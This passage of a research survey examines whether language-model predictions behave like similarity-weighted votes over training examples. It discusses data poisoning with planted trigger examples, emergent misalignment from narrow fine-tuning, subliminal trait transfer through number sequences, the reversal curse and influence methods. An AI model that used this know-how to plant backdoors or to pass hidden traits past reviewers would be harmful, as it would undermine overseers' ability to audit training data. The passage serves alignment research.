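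The effect of planted examples can also rise and then fall as their share grows. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,000 lists of numbers. Some were responses to prompts containing the name Michael, from a model instructed to answer in German. When these made up 30% of the lists, the fine-tuned model answered 58.7% of ordinary questions mentioning Michael in German. It never answered them in German when none or all of the lists were of this kind. A vote cannot produce this rise and fall, and a vote among these training labels could not produce any German, because no list contains a German word.

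### When the share does decide

In other experiments, a small share prevented learning even when the number of examples was enormous. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the model recalled almost nothing about these people, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%.

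Since each person has a distinct name, web text should get little weight in predictions about any of them, and 3,000 copies of a biography should easily win the vote. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total loss most by using its parameters for whatever improves prediction most often, and below a certain share of the training data, the biographies don't help often enough to be stored. This is a serious problem for the weighted-vote hypothesis as an account of small models, because a vote keeps every example, however rarely it is useful. Limited capacity may also explain why planted documents succeed at much lower shares, since linking one phrase to gibberish takes little capacity, while the biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts.

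When Gu and colleagues trained models on a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, the models memorised significantly more than when trained on the full set.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also found that share matters for unusual text. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, repeating each text up to 256 times. Models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised the inserted texts better than models trained on 500 billion. The vote formula allows for both this result and the planted-document results, although they seem to contradict each other. If $Ne$ is 1 in the smaller dataset and 5 in the larger, a text that appears once falls from 50% of the vote to 17%, while one that appears 256 times falls only from 99.6% to 98.1%. Dilution should therefore reduce memorisation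 of texts that appear once but have little effect on those repeated hundreds of times. Alternatively, models trained on the larger dataset may memorise less because they have more time to forget the inserted texts.

On ordinary text, quality falls smoothly as the share of bad data grows. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This increase was roughly proportional to $\epsilon^a$, where $a$ is not a whole number and grows with model size. If random tokens received a share of every vote equal to their share of the data, each correct token's probability would be multiplied by $1-\epsilon$, so 1% of bad data would raise perplexity by about 1% and $a$ would be close to 1 at any model size. The experiment can't separate the effect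 of the share of bad data from that of its count, because each model trained on bad data had the same token budget as its clean counterpart, so the two rose together.

### Removing rare examples and whole topics

In a vote, deleting an example matters most when nothing else supports the same answer. Suppose the only training photograph of a rare bird has a similarity of 1 to a test photograph, and all the images with other labels have a combined weight of 0.5. The correct label gets 67% of the vote, and deleting that photograph reduces it to zero.

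Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports this for image classifiers. They call a training example memorised if networks trained with it are much more likely to label it correctly than networks trained without it. Some memorised examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. Feldman and Zhang argue that networks memorise apparently useless labels because many real categories have a long tail of rare varieties, each with only a few examples.

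This is one of the better matches between networks and similarity-weighted votes, because the examples that matter are rare and similar to the inputs they affect. But kernel regression would usually behave the same way.

The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that a language model's accuracy on a fact depends strongly on how often the fact occurs in the training data, and that accuracy falls when researchers remove related documents. A similarity-weighted vote would produce both effects. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it recalled frequent facts better, but frequency alone did not account for which facts it learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also matter.

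Redundancy like that in the earlier example with 50 passages may explain why filtering out a whole topic works when deleting individual documents does not. O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data makes models' safeguards resistant to tampering, even when anyone can download and retrain the models. On the voting account, a few new documents might be enough to restore one fact, because filtering leaves no competing examples. But each document votes only on the facts it contains, so restoring a whole field would take documents covering all of it.

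### Two answers to the same question

If a model has read two conflicting statements equally often, a vote should give them equal probability. The vote also implies a value for that probability. Suppose a model trained on only one of the statements gives its answer a probability of $q$. The examples supporting that answer then have a total weight of $q$, and everything else has $1-q$. Adding an equal weight $q$ for a second answer brings the total to $1+q$, so each answer should get $q/(1+q)$.

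*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports the probabilities needed to check this. It fine-tuned four language models on conflicting pairs of facts, and fine-tuned separate versions on data without the conflicts. The table compares the forecast with the average probabilities the models gave to the two answers.

| Model | One answer, no conflict | Forecast for each of two | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
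| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 and 0.41 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.34 and 0.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.37 and 0.37 |

The forecast is within 0.05 every time, though no part of it was fitted to the conflicting data. It does assume that each answer has as much support in the mixed data as the single answer had before. The agreement is only moderate evidence for a vote, because any model that learns the frequencies in its training data would also split its probability about equally.

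The split is less even when one answer is right and the errors follow no pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and one or more times with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error generator could produce. The table shows the correct solution's share in a model with 86 million parameters when the errors were random.

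| Wrong solutions per problem | Share if the model copied frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

Random errors therefore got less than their share of the vote. A vote among similar problems wouldn't correct this, since those problems have the same proportion of wrong solutions. The result might still fit a similarity-weighted vote if errors from other problems add votes for wrong solutions outside the set that Krestnikov scored.

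When the errors instead came from one false rule applied consistently, the correct solution's share was 49%, close to the even split expected from a vote. So the model seems to favour correct solutions because they are predictable. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, small transformers memorised random arithmetic errors but did not repeat them on new sums.

Krestnikov also varied how often a consistent false rule appeared in the training solutions, using his smallest model. When 60%, 70% and 80% of them followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability on 72%, 85% and 90% of test problems. A broad vote would favour the false solution every time, and copying one random neighbour would favour it 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. A majority vote of five random neighbours would favour it 68%, 84% and 94% of the time, which is fairly close to the model's results. But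 those results show only how often the false solution was more probable, and many procedures that follow the majority imperfectly would produce similar percentages.

Models also give some sources more weight than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. When one version was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability 64% of the time. To test whether this was because the plain test sentences resembled newspaper prose, they rewrote those sentences in the style of a novel, and the figure was 65%. Similarity of style evidently doesn't determine the weights.

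Another experiment used two groups of invented newspapers, with other texts agreeing with one group nine times as often as with the other. When each group had published one biography of the same person and the two conflicted, the model favoured the group that other texts agreed with more often. A vote with a fixed kernel would be tied, because those other texts are about different people. The model had apparently learned which source to favour from the labels of unrelated examples. The same method reversed the model's preference for newspapers over novels.

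### The order of training

Shuffling the training examples changes neither their labels nor their similarities to a new input, so it cannot change the result of a plain vote. It does change trained networks. Wei and colleagues inserted the same kind of texts at different stages of training and found that models can forget them if the texts aren't repeated. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity indicates how recently it trained on something. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on several sets of invented names, one after another. The model's activity on questions about those names then lined up in the order of training. When they retrained the model on an early set, that set moved to the "most recent" position.

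The simplest fix is to give recent examples more weight. This departs from the hypothesis, in which weights depend only on the inputs, but it keeps the idea of a vote and explains ordinary forgetting. It doesn't explain all the order effects that Souly and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. With 100 planted examples, placing them at the end of training worked well and placing them at the start mostly failed. With 20, they worked at the start but not at the end, which the researchers call surprising. If late examples had more weight, placing them at the end would have worked better in both cases.

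Souly and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters to a place where the planted behaviour is harder to learn, but does not fully remove the behaviour if the model has already learned it. Planted examples were also ineffective at the end of training when the learning rate had fallen steadily, because the model was taking only tiny steps by then. A plain vote omits these effects, which the sums over training steps derived earlier include.

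## Why do some examples change distant answers and leave close ones alone?

Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a few examples can change a network's answers on unrelated subjects, and that other examples leave the answer to almost the same question unchanged. Resemblance in wording or meaning therefore doesn't alone decide how much each training example counts.

### Narrow training, broad changes

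In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in conversations about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a change as emergent misalignment only if it appears on prompts outside the training subject, the content of the responses is also outside that subject, and the change is not just a loss of ability. Researchers have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, with reinforcement learning and even with harmless data.

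The rates of distant change vary a lot. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on datasets of 1,000 examples and tested them for 16 failings, such as deception and sycophancy. They counted a failing only if it rose significantly and by more than the same model drifted after training on harmless questions and answers. Their test set used the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and about 22% of its combinations of model, dataset and failing met both conditions. Not all of these changes are distant, because some datasets deliberately teach the failing being tested.

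*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Severity increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, regardless of how they were pretrained. These counts are hard to compare because rates depend heavily on the dataset and training setup, but neither paper gives evidence that larger models avoid the problem.

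The change isn't always towards bad behaviour. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues describe another result from Betley's group, called weird generalization, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names can take on a nineteenth-century persona, even when it answers questions unrelated to birds.

A vote with a fixed kernel cannot change the relative odds of ordinary answers to an unrelated question when the new examples' labels are all pieces of code or names of birds. If the new examples get a share $v$ of the vote on that question, they multiply the probability of every ordinary answer by $1-v$. A kind reply that was 99 times as likely as a cruel one before training is still 99 times as likely afterwards. Datasets of bad advice are a weaker test of the fixed-kernel explanation, because their answers contain ordinary words that might also occur in a cruel reply.

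### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is even harder to explain by resemblance. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquires the trait.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that preferred cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of responses. A student trained on numbers from the teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%, and a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference did so in 2.9%. If predictions were similarity-weighted votes, training on the numbers would lower the probability of every animal by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged.

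Training data from random-number prompts gave a rate of 90.8%, gibberish prompts gave 63.1%, and medical questions gave only 34.3%. Medical answers passed on less of the preference than lists of numbers did, even though medical answers are presumably closer to a conversation about animals.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point greatly helps transfer between models but is not required. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found no transfer between models with different starting values. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many students on numbers from biased teachers and compared each student's probability for the teacher's animal with those of control students. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical rise among those students.

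| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

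A few pairs of unrelated models did much better than the median, with a rise of up to 61 points. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its written numbers, related models had no consistent advantage. This method is less subliminal, though, because it trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When the researchers removed those names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one.

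Researchers have not settled where in the numbers the signal is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that found it mostly at rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and argues that the student must share the internal structure that turned the teacher's bias into those particular sequences. But Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each one, and 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

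### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can also say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented such facts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, with 30 facts in each order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
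|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model's probability for the correct name was no higher than for a random name from the training data. Adding data, changing the model size and showing extra facts in both orders did not help. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure was not due to an inability to make the inference.

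GPT-4 shows a similar asymmetry with facts about celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data.

The reversal curse is hard to explain if training examples vote on facts, because two statements of the same fact should be close neighbours. It is much easier to explain if they vote on the next token, because that vote works in only one direction, as in the earlier example of France and Paris.

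Newer small models still struggle to reverse facts they were trained on. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on facts stated in only one order, mixed with many other facts stated in both. The model answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. They then trained it to write out full sentences from versions with parts blanked out. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 45% for invented celebrities and 17% for nonsense words, but fell to zero if the blanks never covered the name that came first in the sentence.

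That fits voting on tokens rather well, since blanking out the first name creates a training example for the reverse question. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reverse, as if the model had stored the two separately.

### Facts that no example states

In other experiments, models learn something that is not in any single example. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five real cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of their distances and directions from known places. All the known places were at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained some random error. The model then gave correct answers to questions about City 50337, such as which country it is in and what people eat there, clearly more often than a baseline that swapped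 the code names.

In other tasks, models fine-tuned only on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models fine-tuned only on pairs of numbers could write out the function connecting them. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but success was unreliable, and the models never learned some functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with related ones, including models that can describe a behaviour they were trained to show.

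A model can work out from thousands of distances that a city is Paris, but it can't reverse a single sentence. One likely reason is that the distance examples and the test questions run in the same direction, with "City 50337" in the prompt and the answer left to the model. The model can therefore improve its distances by making its internal representation of "City 50337" more like its representation of Paris, which also makes everything it knows about Paris available. The training examples change which older passages count as relevant, though they contribute no votes for "France" themselves. A fixed kernel does not allow that change.

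### Similarity as overlap of gradients

We can measure similarity with the tangent kernel, the dot product of two outputs' gradients, instead of by meaning. The two outputs can be different tokens after different prompts, such as "cat" after a question about animals and "693" after a list of numbers. If the dot product of their gradients isn't zero, training on one changes the other, even if they seem unrelated to a person.

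This explains subliminal learning. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score for "cat" and $b$ the gradient of the score for a number.

1. The teacher learns to prefer cats by moving its parameters a small distance along $a$, by $\epsilon a$. Its score for the number changes as a side effect, by $\epsilon(a\cdot b)$.
2. The student starts from the teacher's original parameters and trains to copy the new number score. With step size $\eta$, its parameters move by $\eta\epsilon(a\cdot b)\,b$.
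3. The student's score for "cat" therefore changes by
$$\eta\,\epsilon\,(a\cdot b)^2$$

The effect on the student depends on the square of the overlap, because the overlap enters once when the teacher changes and again when the student copies the teacher. A square is never negative, so copying can only move the student towards the teacher's preference or leave it where it was. For example, if the overlap is −0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 1, the teacher's number score falls by 0.05, and copying that fall raises the student's score for "cat" by 0.025. With many numbers, the effects add up to a sum of squares.

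A student with different starting values has different gradients from the teacher's, so the square becomes a product of two different overlaps, which can be negative. In the same example, if the student's overlap is +0.5, copying the teacher lowers the student's score for "cat" by 0.025. Over many numbers, the positive and negative effects tend to cancel.

This is a simple case of Cloud and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's main limit, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, is that it covers only a single step from the shared starting point. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to many steps. They split the student's change into three parts: one that can never point the wrong way, one due to drifting gradients, and one due to interference from other examples. They assume, without proof, that the last two average out.

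Their experiment on handwritten digits supports it. The teacher learned to classify digits but also had extra outputs that received no training. A student with the same starting values as the teacher saw only images of random noise and learned to match those extra outputs. It then classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, compared with 9.5% for a student with different starting values and 8.4% with no training. Noise worked better than real images of digits, which is the opposite of what visual resemblance would suggest. However, the results of Tang and colleagues show that a shared start is not strictly required in language models. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer, and other conditions may be enough.

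Gradient overlap can also be zero between outputs that look closely related. The simplest model of facts is a table $W$ with one adjustable score for each pair of input name and output name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the score for input Alice and output Bob. The reverse question, "Who is Bob's wife?", uses the score for input Bob and output Alice, which is a different parameter, so the two gradients don't overlap. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models, where an update that helps predict B from A need not store anything about A where the model looks up B.

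Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a one-layer transformer suffers from the reversal curse. They also added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet they raised a billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

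Their explanation is that gradient descent tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and is lower for simpler tables. Leave out the relation words and write the table for one couple with inputs as columns and outputs as rows, both in the order Alice, Bob. Training on the forward fact alone requires only the bottom-left entry to be 1. The simplest such table has zeros elsewhere, including the entry for the reverse question. The identity sentences also require ones on the diagonal, which leaves two obvious candidates:

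$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with norm } 2.24,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{with norm } 2$$

The second is simpler and contains the reverse fact. No training example supplied a vote for "Alice" after "Bob", so counting votes would miss this effect.

The prediction is still a sum over training examples, but it can no longer be read as a vote, because the overlaps can be negative and an example labelled "693" can raise the probability of "cat".

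### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could avoid such side effects altogether. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs the fine-tuning was not meant to affect, and prove a lower bound on it.

The argument is easiest when the gradients stay fixed:

1. Gradient descent moves the parameters only along combinations of the gradients of the fine-tuning examples. These combinations form the *tangent space* of the fine-tuning set.
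2. Let $r$ be the list of errors that fine-tuning has to remove. If a unit of movement can change the fine-tuning outputs by at most $\sigma$, the parameters must move at least $\|r\|/\sigma$.
3. The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ measures how much movement in that space disturbs the other outputs. Any unit of movement changes them by at least $\gamma^2$ in average squared terms.
4. Combining these gives

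$$\text{spillover}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\gamma^2\|r\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A model with two parameters, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, shows how similarity differs from distance. Suppose fine-tuning raises $w_1$ by 1 to increase the output at (1, 0) by 1. The output at the distant point (3, 10) then rises by 3, while the output at the much closer point (0, 0.5) does not change.

For networks whose gradients change, the theorem gives the same limit up to a constant, under added conditions that keep the parameters close to where they started, as in the linearized fine-tuning that Malladi and colleagues studied. Penalizing parameter movement doesn't necessarily reduce spillover, because the edit still has to move the parameters in directions that affect other outputs. In experiments with small artificial models, such a penalty reduced the movement substantially but left large spillover wherever the overlap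 was large.

Spillover in these experiments could even grow as the other inputs moved farther from the fine-tuning examples. This makes sense, at least for the linear model, because an input's gradient there is the input itself, so larger inputs have larger gradients.

The theorem does not yet explain emergent misalignment. It assumes squared error, and because $\gamma$ describes the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, the limit weakens as the number of examples grows. Emergent misalignment datasets often contain a thousand or more. Most importantly, the theorem limits only the size of the change, so a model that became kinder everywhere would satisfy it as well as one that became cruel. Awasthi and colleagues call for a more detailed test on real language models.

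### A trait that governs many answers

The rival account explains distant changes by the direction in which training shifts the model. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and it may represent traits such as malice in a form that affects all its answers. The easiest way to fit bad medical advice could then be to make the model slightly more malicious in general, which would change its answers wherever malice is relevant.

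Subliminal learning provides good evidence for this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. They also found that the student learns a similar vector. When they cancelled the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students learned almost no preference. Cancelling the student's own vector after training removed over half of the preference.

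Steering the original model with an animal's vector also predicted fairly well whether a preference for that animal would later pass to students (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals). Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect never transferred. Tang and colleagues are more sceptical. In their small models, this relationship disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal, which is easier to measure. They also got transfer with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought impossible.

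The two accounts can both be true. If one trait shifts many answers, the gradients of those answers share a component, so their overlap is large. In the trait account, that component represents the trait, so we can guess the direction of a change by reading the data. The trait probably can't explain everything by itself, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that some test questions draw more misaligned answers than others. Its effect would also have to depend on something about the question.

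### Can anyone forecast spillover before training?

Trait-based forecasts have done better on language models so far, partly because nobody seems to have tried gradient overlap on the same task. Chen and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a given dataset would make a given model show a given failing, and scored the answers by AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the tabular models.

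Leading language models did poorly at this. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they simply read 100 training examples and answered, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. A language model investigates the dataset and rates how coherently the data push towards each failing. For each failing, a simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: its rating, the highest rating for any failing, how often it emerged in earlier experiments, and how often the model being trained already showed it. The formula relies almost entirely on the highest rating, which measures how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of *any* kind. That rating had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failings that emerged.

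The trait account predicts this, and resemblance can't easily explain it, because the rating for that particular failing adds so little. But the system has to detect something wrong in the text, and it would presumably detect nothing in a list of numbers from a cat-loving teacher. The forecasts also concern multiple-choice answers. When Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from an ordinary dataset, the retrained models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but an audit of longer conversations with GPT-4.1 showed no clear benefit.

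### Tracing a broad change to particular examples

Standard influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a particular output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that these functions find examples that share the output's incidental details. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of ordinary and misaligned opinions and asked it about revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Influence functions traced the answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

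Kowal and colleagues instead estimate each example's effect on a trait. They take a vector $v$ for "evil" in the model's internal activity and calculate how much each training example raised the activity along $v$. For the same answer, this method picked out text about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

One test of the rankings was to remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain. The test used four datasets (opinions, medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems), each half ordinary and half misaligned. Removing top-ranked examples made the models less evil, as judged by another language model, and Concept Influence did better than influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 out of 100 to about 10. The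 ranking therefore does more than separate misaligned examples from ordinary ones.

Their formulas also allow a rough comparison between the two accounts. Leaving out the Hessian, the estimated effect of a training example on the trait is, up to its sign,

$$v^\top M\,g$$

where $g$ describes how the example's error depends on the model's internal activity, and $M$ is a tangent kernel that compares the example with the test question. Kowal and colleagues also tried faster versions that replace $M$ with the identity matrix, which drops the comparison between the two inputs. What remains is how strongly the example pushes towards the trait, whatever the question.

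If a general trait explained everything, these versions should work about as well as the full method. They did well for opinions and medical advice, better than ordinary influence functions. But they were unreliable for the mathematics mistakes, and the simplest one sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The missing similarity may not be the only cause, because the faster versions also drop the Hessian. Still, a wrong sum doesn't look evil, so finding out that training on it makes a model behave worse elsewhere apparently requires working out how it changes the parameters.
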